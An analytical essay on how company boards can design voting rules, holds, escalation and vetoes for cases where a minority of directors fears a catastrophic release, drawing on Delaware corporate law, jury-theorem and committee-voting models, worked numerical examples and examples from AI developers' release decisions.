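# Decision rules for boards when a minority believes a catastrophic risk is present

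## The decision and the parts of a rule

A board of seven directors is about to vote on whether its company should release a new product. Five of them have reviewed the test results and are satisfied. The other two, who are competent and have read the same results, think the product could kill many people but cannot prove it. On most boards, the majority would prevail and the company would release the product.

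A decision rule is the procedure that turns the separate judgments of directors into one act of the company. Some organisations have rules for cases where a minority believes a catastrophic risk is present. These rules may let a few members stop the vote, raise the bar for approval, impose a delay that ends on a set date, require the dispute to be sent to someone else, create a separate safety committee, or require the majority to answer a written objection. Space agencies, nuclear regulators, drug trials and legislatures have used versions of them for decades, and AI companies have begun to write their own. The difficulty is much the same in all these settings, because either the majority or the minority may be wrong, and a rule that lets a few members stop a disaster may also let them block everything else.

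A release decision is the board's choice whether to launch, deploy or continue something that could do great harm. A minority alarm is a stated belief, held by fewer than half of those deciding, that a release carries a catastrophic risk.

### How a board votes

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* governs a large share of big American companies. Under it, the board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. The board acts by voting at meetings, which require a quorum, the minimum number of directors who must be present. The default quorum is a majority of all the seats, or four on a board of seven, and a majority of the directors present then decides. A company can raise either number in its charter (its founding document) or its bylaws (its internal rules). It can also lower the quorum, but not below a third of the seats.

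Courts enforce quorum requirements. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, the only director left on a three-seat board had issued himself twenty-five million shares. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that he had no power to do so, because one director out of three is not a quorum.

Under the default rules, whether the board of seven approves a release can depend on who attends and who abstains, regardless of how dangerous the product is. If all seven directors attend, a release needs four votes. If only four attend, it needs three, but if those four include both of the alarmed directors, the vote ties at two each and the release fails. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because approval requires a majority of the directors present. With three for, two against and two abstaining, the release is not approved.

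A company's officers, such as the chief executive, run it from day to day, and the board of directors can replace them. But Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. The five satisfied directors may be confident because of a single briefing from people who want to ship.

A regulator stands outside the company and gets its power from statute, so the directors cannot outvote it. Some outside bodies have less power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a proposal for making a US government programme to build human-level AI safer, compares the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners set binding policy on reactor safety, with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the Department of Energy must answer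 but may reject. Sometimes a government only makes a request. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer.

AI developers now often face release decisions of this kind. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. OpenAI replied that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it may hold back even at a cost. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September over security concerns raised by its own researchers.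 A rule that only directors can invoke would not have covered these concerns, because staff raised them.

### Two ways to be wrong

The board can miss a hazard by releasing something dangerous, or raise a false alarm by delaying or stopping something safe. Animals face the same problem. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) describes how an animal that hears a noise may run when there is no predator or stay put when there is one.

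Changing the number of votes needed for approval trades one error for the other. If all seven directors must approve, the board will miss fewer hazards but hold up more good products, and letting any one director approve has the opposite effect. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) credits the economists Sah and Stiglitz with formalising this trade-off, and proves that for a given committee the best approval threshold never falls as wrong approvals become more harmful.

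Simple majority rule treats both options the same way, a property theorists call neutrality. With all seven directors present and voting, it takes four votes to release and four to hold back. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that is neutral, treats all voters alike and responds properly when a voter changes sides. Neutrality is a virtue when the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, but when one is far worse, a board that uses majority rule is still acting as if they were equally bad.

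Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the best-known argument that majorities get things right, makes the same assumption. The theorem states that if each member is more likely right than wrong, and members err independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. Marshall and colleagues show that it tacitly treats members as equally accurate whether or not the danger is present. One would expect equal accuracy if danger and safety were equally likely and both errors were equally harmful. When those conditions fail, they find, majority voting is often not the best rule. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because people who share evidence tend to be wrong together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Five votes based on one management briefing are therefore much weaker evidence than five separate opinions.

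A rule that leans toward holding back favours one answer before anyone has looked at the evidence. Some people treat this as a decisive objection, but Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, which defends a three-fifths vote for new government spending, seems right to reply that this bias needs a justification and may well have one.

When the risk is catastrophic, the case for delay is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a month's delay costs the company $20 million, the disaster would do $20 billion of harm, and a month of further testing would catch the fault. A director who wants to minimize expected loss should vote to wait if the chance of disaster is above about one in a thousand. Being 95 percent sure that the product is safe is therefore not enough to justify a yes vote, because a 5 percent chance of disaster is about 50 times that threshold.

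The board's choices also differ in how reversible they are. If it delays a product, it can still release it next month, but if it releases the product, it may be unable to recall it and cannot revive anyone the product kills. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. For the board, the premium is a month of lost sales, which buys the chance to decide again knowing more. That money is mostly wasted if nobody tests anything during the delay.

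Sunstein also argues for special precautions against catastrophe because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and because political actors put off precautions that impose burdens now for benefits in the distant future. A board with a launch date probably has similar tendencies.

The argument does not always favour waiting. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when patients die while a good drug is in review. And a company can partly undo some releases. If customers use an AI model through the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict access later, which is one of the reasons Schuett and colleagues give for releasing models that way. Once anyone can download the model itself, the developer can no longer do this.

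A board can put extra caution into its voting rule or into each director's threshold for voting no, but doing both may make it far too timid. Suppose each director already votes no whenever the risk looks greater than one in a thousand. A no can then come from a director who still thinks catastrophe is very unlikely. Marshall and colleagues' analysis implies that if members are quick enough to raise the alarm, the best rule can require more than half of them to do so before the group reacts. Directors should therefore agree on what question they are voting on before they argue about how many votes to require.

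### Six things to settle

A board that wants a rule for minority alarms has to settle six things:

1. Who may raise an alarm. It could be any director, certain directors, the head of safety, or any employee.
2. How many people must join before the alarm counts.
3. What evidence they must give, from a bare statement of worry to a failed test or a worked-out account of how the disaster would happen.
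4. What the alarm triggers. In rising order of force, this can be an entry in the record, a written reply, escalation (passing the disagreement to a higher or separate authority, which must decide it), a hold (a delay that ends on a set date unless someone renews it under stated conditions), or an outright stop.
5. How long the effect lasts.
6. Who can lift it, and how. A decision to go ahead despite the alarm, made by a stated procedure, is an override.

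Hastings-Woodhouse describes about the simplest working example, a cable along the production line in Toyota's factories. Any one person on the line may pull it on suspicion alone, and production stops automatically while people deal with the problem. A company can require this little when a stop is short and the line can start again afterwards.

Hastings-Woodhouse's own proposal covers AI training runs, which are more expensive to interrupt. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt it. They might then have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk teams within the hour, and if the threat looked credible, the matter would reach the board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say. Before training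 resumed, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting.

Even an hour's stop could be abused, and Hastings-Woodhouse considers the possibility of sabotage. A milder version would let staff only request a pause, and a review team would have to consider the request quickly. This protects the project better against saboteurs but is less effective against a danger that develops in minutes, and nobody yet knows how fast such dangers would develop.

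A board can easily settle one of the six parts and forget the rest. For example, "Any two directors may delay a release" doesn't specify how long the delay lasts, what grounds the two must give, or whether they may delay the release again the day after the first delay ends. If they may, they in effect have a veto, which is a power to stop a decision that the others cannot override by an ordinary vote.

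The danger in any such power is a standing blockade, in which repeated or indefinite use of a stopping power prevents any release, whatever the evidence. A board can make one possible by accident. Schuett and colleagues warn that if the required majority or the quorum is too high, a board may be unable to adopt certain decisions, which biases it towards inaction. If the board of seven raises its quorum from four to six, two directors can block every release by not attending.

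In a blockade, no test result would change the board's decision, even if the directors responsible are sincere. A long stop isn't necessarily a blockade. If a board holds a product back for three years because it keeps failing a safety test, but would release it the week it passed, the decision still depends on evidence.

The rules that organisations use fall into five families. Formal dissent lets a single director put a written disagreement on the record, which the majority must answer, but the release can go ahead. Escalation moves the decision about the alarm from the divided board to a higher or separate authority. A safety committee, a body separate from management that reviews risk, changes who raises the alarm and may also have the power to delay or stop a release. A hold lets a small group stop a release on fairly modest evidence because it expires automatically. A supermajority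 (a required share of votes above one half) or a veto sets how few people can stop a release, usually without requiring evidence or setting an end date. The two alarmed directors cannot stop a release that needs five of seven votes, but they can block it indefinitely if it needs six.

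## Working out how many alarmed directors should be enough

Whether two alarmed directors out of seven should be able to hold up a release depends on how common dangerous products are, how often directors are wrong, and how bad each kind of mistake is. A board with rough estimates of these can calculate the answer. The numbers below are illustrative, but the method works with any others.

### The calculation for seven directors

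Suppose there is one dangerous release for every thousand safe ones, so the odds of danger are 0.001 before anyone examines the product. Each director then examines it separately and raises an alarm with probability 0.7 if it is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. An alarm is therefore 3.5 times as likely if the product is dangerous, so under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 3.5. A director stays silent with probability 0.3 if the product is dangerous and 0.8 if it is safe, so each silence multiplies the odds by 0.375.

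If k of the seven directors raise an alarm, and they judge independently, the odds of danger become:

0.001 × 3.5ᵏ × 0.375⁷⁻ᵏ

With two alarms, the probability is about 0.00009, or one in 11,000. The two alarms multiply the odds by about 12, but the silence of the other five directors divides them by about 135.

Next come the costs, in units of what the company loses by cancelling a safe product. A catastrophe costs 100 and a delay costs 0.02. If the unit is $1 billion, the catastrophe costs $100 billion and the delay costs $20 million, the same as the month's delay in the earlier example. During the delay, testers find a real danger 80 percent of the time, and the company then cancels the product at no further loss. They never condemn a safe product. If p is the probability of danger, the expected losses are:

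- Release: 100p
- Delay: 0.02 + 20p, because the testers miss a fifth of real dangers
- Cancel: 1 − p

Delay is better than release when p is above one in 4,000, and cancellation is better than delay when p is above about one in 21.

| Alarms | Probability of danger | Loss if released | Loss if delayed | Loss if cancelled | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 1.00 | Release |
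| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.020 | 1.00 | Release |
| 2 | 0.009% | 0.009 | 0.022 | 1.00 | Release |
| 3 | 0.085% | 0.085 | 0.037 | 1.00 | Delay |
| 4 | 0.79% | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.99 | Delay |
| 5 | 6.9% | 6.9 | 1.4 | 0.93 | Cancel |
| 6 | 41% | 41 | 8.2 | 0.59 | Cancel |
| 7 | 87% | 87 | 17 | 0.13 | Cancel |

On these numbers, the board should release the product despite its two alarmed directors. Three alarmed directors would be enough to justify a delay, and five would be enough to justify cancelling. If the board had no option to delay, it should release the product even with four of its seven members alarmed, because the expected loss from releasing (0.79) would still be smaller than the loss from cancelling (0.99). A minority of three can change the decision here only because a delay loses little.

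Before anyone has examined the product, the chance that it is dangerous is about one in 1,000, which is already above the one in 4,000 at which delay becomes worthwhile. Release is therefore justified only if enough directors examine the product and find nothing wrong to bring the chance below that threshold.

The next table shows what share of dangerous releases and what share of safe ones the rule would stop at each possible threshold.

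| Alarms needed | Dangerous releases caught | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 79% |
| 2 | over 99% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% |
| 4 | 87% | 3% |
| 5 | 65% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 33% | 0.04% |
| 7 | 8% | 0.001% |

If any one director can trigger the rule, it will flag nearly four in five safe products. Raising the threshold from one director to three removes most of those false alarms, and the rule still catches more than 97 percent of the dangerous products it caught before. The tradeoff gets worse after that. Going from four directors to five lowers the share of dangerous products caught by 22 percentage points, while the false alarm rate falls by less than three points.

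A board that released everything would lose an average of about $100 million per release. Cancelling whenever a majority raised an alarm would reduce the average loss to $46 million, and requiring five alarms to cancel would reduce it to $40 million. If the board also delayed at three or four alarms, the average loss would fall to $17 million.

### Why a simple majority is usually the wrong number

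A majority of this board does well by Condorcet's standard. Shapley and Grofman give the formula behind his jury theorem in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*. If each of N members is right with probability p, the chance that exactly h of them are right is the number of ways to choose h members from N, times pʰ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ. The chance that a majority is right is the sum of these values for every h from the smallest majority up to N. With p at 0.7, one director is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three 78 percent and a majority of seven 87 percent. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100 percent if p is above one half, and zero if p is below it. Shapley and Grofman call the assumption that everyone is equally skilled "highly unrealistic", but add that the average skill can stand in for p if skill varies symmetrically around it.

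Condorcet's formula leaves out the costs, though. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, worked out what a group should do when the costs differ, when one answer is more likely from the start, and when some members are better judges than others. Their rule adds up three things:

- Each member's vote, +1 for release or −1 for cancellation, multiplied by a weight. The weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that member's chance of being right and ln is the natural logarithm.
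- The logarithm of the prior odds that release is correct.
- The logarithm of the ratio between what the group gains by correctly releasing and what it gains by correctly cancelling.

The group should release if the total is positive and cancel if it is negative.

When all n members are equally skilled, this reduces to a quota. The share of members who must favour cancellation is ½[1 + (γ + δ)/(nβ)], where β is each member's weight, and γ and δ are the second and third items in the list. Suppose each of the seven directors is right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the product is dangerous. Then β is 1.1, γ is 6.9 (because safe products outnumber dangerous ones by a thousand to one) and δ is −4.6 (because a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as a needless cancellation). The required share is 65 percent, or 4.5 votes, so five directors must vote to cancel.

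The rarity of danger raises the number of alarmed directors that should be needed to cancel a release, and the size of the catastrophe lowers it. People who argue for a minority veto tend to stress the size and forget the rarity. If a catastrophe were 1,000 times as bad as a needless cancellation, the two effects would balance exactly and a simple majority would be the right rule. On the original figures, and with no option to delay, three directors should be able to cancel a release only if a catastrophe is about 1,200 times as bad as a needless cancellation.

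Nitzan and Paroush assume that members are equally good at recognising danger and safety. The seven directors don't fit this assumption because they catch 70 percent of dangers but correctly clear 80 percent of safe products. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan derived the best rule for committees like this one in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1997). Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich mention that someone making a medical diagnosis may be relatively poor at recognising healthy patients.

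For a board whose members are all alike, the answer is still a quota. An action is worth taking when the number of alarms exceeds:

[ln(T/O) + n ln(1/s)] / ln(a/s)

O is the prior odds of danger, T is the odds at which the action becomes worthwhile, and a and s are the factors by which each alarm and each silence multiply the odds. For the board of seven, this gives about 2.5 alarmed directors for a delay and 4.8 for cancellation, which round up to the three and five in the first table.

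### One director who knows more than the other six

Equal votes make little sense when directors differ widely in what they know. Suppose one of the seven is a specialist who raises an alarm for 90 percent of dangerous products and only 2 percent of safe ones. The specialist's alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by 45. The other six have no relevant information, so their votes should not change the odds. If the specialist objects, the probability of danger is 4.3 percent, and the expected loss is 4.3 from releasing, 0.96 from cancelling and 0.88 from delaying. Delay is therefore the best choice, even though only one director objects.

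The result depends on the six knowing nothing. If they had examined the product and were as reliable as the directors in the original example, their silence would lower the chance of danger to about one in 8,000, and the board should release the product. A board with six unalarmed directors therefore needs to find out whether they are uninformed or have reliably assessed the product. It also needs a way to check that the specialist is as reliable as claimed.

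According to Nitzan and Paroush, one expert should decide alone if and only if that expert's weight is greater than the combined weights of all the others plus any advantage one option has from the prior and the costs. Weights are logarithms, so they grow slowly. A director who is right 90 percent of the time deserves only twice the weight of one who is right 75 percent.

Few boards would agree to give some directors more votes than others, and they may not need to. Franz Dietrich proves a similar result for groups whose members report a probability instead of voting yes or no. A director who thinks there is a 0.5 percent chance of disaster and one who thinks there is a 60 percent chance may both vote no. Asking each director for a probability would record that difference and takes little effort.

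### When directors make the same mistake

So far the directors have judged independently. Suppose instead that the two alarmed directors did their own analysis, while the five satisfied ones all relied on one management briefing that is about as reliable as a single director. Their five judgments then count as one. The chance of danger rises from one in 11,000 to about one in 220, and the board should delay, even though the vote is still five to two.

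Shared sources can weaken an alarm in the same way. If five directors object because they all read the same memo, and the other two have looked independently and found nothing, the chance of danger is about one in 2,000. That is high enough to justify a delay but far too low for the cancellation that five independent alarms would justify.

A board often won't know whether its members have judged independently. Suppose that they do so half the time, and that the other half all seven follow one briefing, which is right as often as a single director would be. A threshold of three alarms would then catch 84 percent of dangers instead of 97 percent, and its false alarm rate would rise from 15 to 17 percent. At a threshold of five, the false alarm rate would rise from 0.5 to 10 percent, because one misleading briefing could lead all seven directors to raise the alarm. A high threshold gives much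 less protection against false alarms than the table suggests if directors tend to rely on the same source.

If all seven directors stay silent and their judgments are independent, the chance of danger is about one in a million. With the common briefing, the chance is about one in 3,400, and delay is narrowly the best choice. Unanimous silence is then more worrying than two alarms and five silences, because two alarms prove that the directors weren't all following the briefing.

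*When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on verdicts by panels of judges, reaches a similar conclusion about courts that someone may have captured. If judges see independent evidence, the court needs to know only the number of votes to convict. If capture is possible, a unanimous vote to convict might result from overwhelming evidence or from capture, and the two are hard to tell apart. The best rule is then to acquit when the vote to convict is unanimous and convict when there is a bare dissent. The paper cites the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, as one institution with such a rule. A company board is unlikely to copy it, but before taking comfort from a vote of seven to nothing, a board could reasonably ask how many of its seven members did any checking of their own.

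### Whether one person should be able to stop a release

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when each of several people can act without the others' consent. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, so the planet cools anyway.

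In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each person has a probability p of wrongly seeing a harmful action as beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 percent chance of making the mistake. The chance that someone acts is then about half with four people and 70 percent with seven. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and in a larger group that person is likely to overestimate the value by more.

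Bostrom and colleagues argue that the power to veto an action is "formally equivalent" to the power to take one alone, but with the opposite effect. If any one member can prevent an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group does too little instead of too much. They point to the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution, and to committees that cannot meet unless everyone turns up. In the table above, a one-alarm rule has the same effect when it blocks 79 percent of safe products.

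This seems right about how often a group will err, but it doesn't address how much the errors cost. If one alarm were enough to cancel a product, the board of seven would lose about $790 million per release on average, nearly eight times what it would lose by releasing everything with no safety rule. If one alarm only caused a delay, and five were still needed to cancel, the average loss would be $27 million. That is worse than the $17 million from requiring three alarms for a delay, but far better than having no rule. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is milder when people can undo the action, which is true of a one-person delay only if the delay actually ends.

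They suggest three solutions. People can share their evidence and reasoning. They can correct for their own position, so that someone with the power to stop a product asks how bad it is likely to be given that everyone else thinks it is fine. Or they can keep their own view but defer to the group when acting, for instance by holding a majority vote. In a simulation with five people, majority voting came close to the result that perfect knowledge would give.

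That last result does not transfer well to catastrophes, because the simulation uses bell-curve errors and includes no rare, enormous loss. Bostrom and colleagues see it as a merit that majority voting follows the middle estimate and so resists outliers, but on a safety board the outlier may be the one person who found the fault.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this objection its main argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that if other pressures already discourage people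 from acting alone, the curse may bring a group closer to the right amount of independent action. Likewise, if directors are reluctant to object in front of their colleagues, a rule that looks too sensitive on paper may be about right in practice.

### Directors who vote against their own evidence

The calculation also assumes that directors say what they think. In 1998 the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied juries that must be unanimous to convict, and showed that this rule can give sensible jurors a reason not to vote honestly. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others have voted guilty, so each juror should assume that they have. If the others voted honestly, their votes are strong evidence of guilt.

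*Strategic Reasoning in Jury Decisions*, by Çelebi and Penczynski, gives an example in which guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start and each juror sees a private clue that is right two thirds of the time. A juror whose own clue points to innocence should put the chance of guilt at 33 percent. If two other jurors have honestly voted guilty, the chance is 67 percent. If six have, it is 97 percent, and the juror should vote to convict despite the clue.

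If every juror reasoned this way, the votes would contain no information, so the theory predicts that some jurors will vote against their clues and some won't. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no juror can do better by changing only their own behaviour. In this equilibrium, a unanimity rule convicts more innocent defendants and acquits more guilty ones than simple majority rule does.

A board that needs all seven votes to release a product is in the same position. An alarmed director's vote matters only if the other six vote in favour, and six honest votes in favour plus one alarm put the chance of danger at about one in 100,000. In equilibrium, on this board's numbers, an alarmed director votes yes anyway about 38 percent of the time. The rule then stops 98 percent of dangerous products, compared with nearly all of them under honest voting, and 61 percent of safe ones, compared with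 79 percent. This is a slight improvement on balance, because most lone alarms are false, but it means an alarmed director may not tell the others what they noticed.

Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that this model leaves out two features of real juries. Jurors talk before they vote, and when they cannot agree, the usual result is a mistrial, after which another jury may hear the case. Coughlan showed that with either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under certain general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

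The possibility of a mistrial changes the reasoning because one juror can now block an acquittal as well as a conviction. A juror's vote can matter when all the others favour guilt or when they all favour innocence, so the fact that it matters is no longer evidence only of guilt. A delay is similar for a board because it postpones the choice, although most boards do not require unanimity to cancel a product.

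Talking helps less when people want different things. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) notes that Coughlan also proved that full information sharing is impossible in the standard model when members' preferences differ. In the paper's own model, members' information can be more or less consistent, and full sharing followed by honest voting is possible in many cases, even if members might still disagree afterwards. A director who cares mostly about the launch date and one who cares mostly about accidents may therefore be able to trust each other's reports, but this isn't guaranteed. Feddersen has also been cautious about his own result. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports that Feddersen was studying how voting rules affect people's incentives to talk and suspected that unanimity encourages discussion less than some people think.

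Laboratory tests support part of the theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people, each with some private information, a decision like a jury's. The experimenters varied whether conviction required a majority or unanimity, and whether the group could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

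The group results, however, did not match the theory. In Çelebi and Penczynski's comparison, the theory predicts that unanimous juries will convict an innocent defendant 16 percent of the time with three members and 21 percent with six. The juries run by Guarnaschelli and colleagues did so 19 percent of the time with three members and 3 percent with six. Enough people voted honestly that the larger jury wrongly convicted far less often, as common sense would suggest.

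Çelebi and Penczynski ran their own experiment with 96 people at the University of Mannheim to find out why. After seeing one ball, subjects had to guess which of two urns it came from. A correct group decision paid €2 and a wrong one 20 cents. Pairs of subjects played as a single juror and sent each other messages, which research assistants sorted by depth of reasoning. About half the messages showed simple honest reasoning, 29 percent showed strategic reasoning, and 21 percent showed hardly any. People who reasoned strategically voted against what their own ball suggested more than 90 percent of the time. People reasoned less strategically in groups of six than in groups of three, apparently because the problem was harder. When the draws were independent, wrong convictions fell from 16 percent with three jurors to 2 percent with six.

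The experiments used small stakes and made guilt and innocence equally likely, unlike a decision about a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe. Still, they make it hard to believe that strategic voting would ruin a unanimity rule on a board of seven. Some directors would probably talk themselves out of objecting, but most would probably vote according to their own judgment.

### Numbers that nobody knows

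Nobody can measure the prior odds of danger for a new kind of product, but the number of alarms needed is not very sensitive to them. Each director who raises an alarm instead of staying silent multiplies the odds of danger by about nine, so a tenfold change in the prior odds changes the threshold by about one director. If one release in 100 is dangerous, two alarms are enough for a delay and four for cancellation. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the board needs four alarms for a delay and six for cancellation.

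A tenfold change in the harm from a catastrophe has the same effect. Two directors would be enough for a delay if a catastrophe did about 275 times as much harm as a needless cancellation, instead of 100 times as much. A board could easily reach that figure by counting harm to the public as well as to the company.

Directors' error rates are uncertain. A board can estimate how often its members raise false alarms by looking at past products that turned out to be safe, but it will rarely have seen enough disasters to know how often they object to dangerous ones. The number of alarms needed depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If directors objected to only 5 percent of safe products instead of 20 percent, two alarms would justify a delay with the original prior and costs. An objection is therefore less informative when it comes from a director who objects frequently.

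Directors can also reasonably disagree about the prior and the costs. Suppose all seven agree that there have been two independent alarms and five independent silences. A director who started from one chance in 100 should want a delay, while one who started from one in 1,000 should want to release. More discussion of the test results won't settle this, because they already agree on those. A director may even raise an alarm solely because of a high prior, in which case the other directors learn nothing new about the product from it.

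A board that cannot agree on these numbers can still agree on a threshold, because being off by one alarm adds little to the average loss. With the original figures, delaying at two alarms instead of three raises the average loss from $17 million to $20 million per release, and waiting for four raises it to $22 million. Letting three alarms cancel a product instead of delaying it would be a much larger mistake, with an average loss of about $151 million, more than the board would lose by releasing everything.

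## What company law gives a minority director and asks of a warned board

If a board has no rule for minority alarms, the company law of its home state determines what effect an alarm has. In Delaware, the two alarmed directors lose by five votes to two, and the company can release the product the same afternoon. But the law gives them a few ways to force a discussion and see the evidence. It also gives the other five directors a fairly weak reason to take a warning seriously.

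### What two directors can do on their own

Boards often act without meeting, by circulating a resolution for everyone to sign. Under section 141(f) of the Delaware Code, this works only if every director consents in writing or electronically. If one director refuses, the board has to meet before it can act, and the alarmed directors can make their case there and ask for it to be recorded in the minutes. The delay may be short, because directors can meet by conference call and a company's bylaws often require only a day or two of notice.

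Before the meeting, the two can look for evidence in the company's records. Section 220 gives inspection rights to directors as well as stockholders, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes. Under section 220(d), a director may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. A director who suspects that management's briefing left out some failed tests can therefore demand the test results. But a court order could easily arrive after the launch, and the right covers only records that already exist. The company may also be able to withhold its lawyers' advice once a director has openly become its adversary, as the Court of Chancery explained in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013).

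None of this lets a minority director stop a release. A director acting alone can't suspend the launch, order a new test or speak for the company. Publishing the test results would probably breach the director's duty of confidentiality. A director also can't sue on the company's behalf to block the release, because the Delaware Supreme Court left such suits to stockholders in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008).

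The majority can take the decision away from the two alarmed directors. Section 141(c) lets a board create a committee of one or more directors and give it nearly all of the board's powers. A committee can't change the bylaws or approve matters that need a stockholder vote, but neither limit covers an ordinary product release. The five satisfied directors could give the decision to a committee of three from their group, and the alarmed directors would have no vote on it.

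The five can't dismiss the two, however. Under section 141(k), that power belongs to the stockholders, who can normally remove any director by a majority of the shares without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, the stockholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. A founder who controls most of the votes may be able to remove the alarmed directors without any other stockholder's support.

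### Stronger powers that a company can create

Delaware's defaults are easy to change. A company can raise the number of votes that a decision needs. Under section 141(d), its charter can also give some directors more votes than others, so the specialist in the earlier example could lawfully have three votes. Under section 141(a), a charter can assign some of the board's powers to people outside the board.

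The document that contains the rule affects how easily the board can repeal it. A board can usually repeal its own policy by an ordinary majority, the same majority the policy is meant to restrain. At most companies, it can also change the bylaws. Changing the charter generally requires a stockholder vote as well as board approval, so a rule written there is much harder to drop in the week before a launch.

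A company can also grant a veto by contract. Before the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required his approval for eighteen kinds of decision. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down the approval requirements because they covered so much of the board's work, and Delaware law gives the management of a company to its board. The court noted that the company could have achieved most of what it wanted through its charter.

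The Delaware legislature responded to the Moelis ruling within months by adding section 122(18) to the statute. A company may now promise a current or future stockholder that it will not take specified actions without the consent of a named person or body, even if its charter contains no such veto. The company must receive something in return, and the contract can't contain anything that would be unlawful in a charter. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the stockholder had sued too late. It reasoned that the vetoes were at most voidable, meaning they stood unless someone challenged them in time.

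Section 122(18) seems broad enough to allow a safety veto. An investor could require the company, as a condition of funding, to promise that it will release no product without the consent of, say, a panel of three engineers. The directors would keep their legal duties, but they couldn't lawfully ignore the contract. The statute doesn't require whoever holds such a veto to give reasons or to lift it by a certain date, so the contract would have to include those terms.

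### The duty to oversee

Directors who override a warning may worry about being sued if it turns out to be correct. The charters of most large Delaware companies free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. A stockholder who sues over a disaster therefore usually has to prove disloyalty.

The standard for holding directors liable for failed oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose employees had made illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly fail to oversee the company, either by setting up no system for reporting serious risks to the board or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring its reports, including warning signs that lawyers call red flags.

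For two decades, hardly any of these suits got far. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived one against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no requirement that managers report on it. Managers had received positive tests for listeria, but the board's minutes did not show that the directors had heard about them. Blue Bell replied that it followed government food rules and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

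Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In each crash, software that relied on a single faulty sensor had pushed the plane's nose down. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) allowed stockholders to pursue claims that the board had failed to set up a system for monitoring safety and had ignored warnings, including the first crash. The complaint alleged that none of the board's five standing committees had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, and that the audit committee, which handled risk in general, never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from its development to its grounding. The ruling did not decide whether the board was liable, and Boeing settled two months later.

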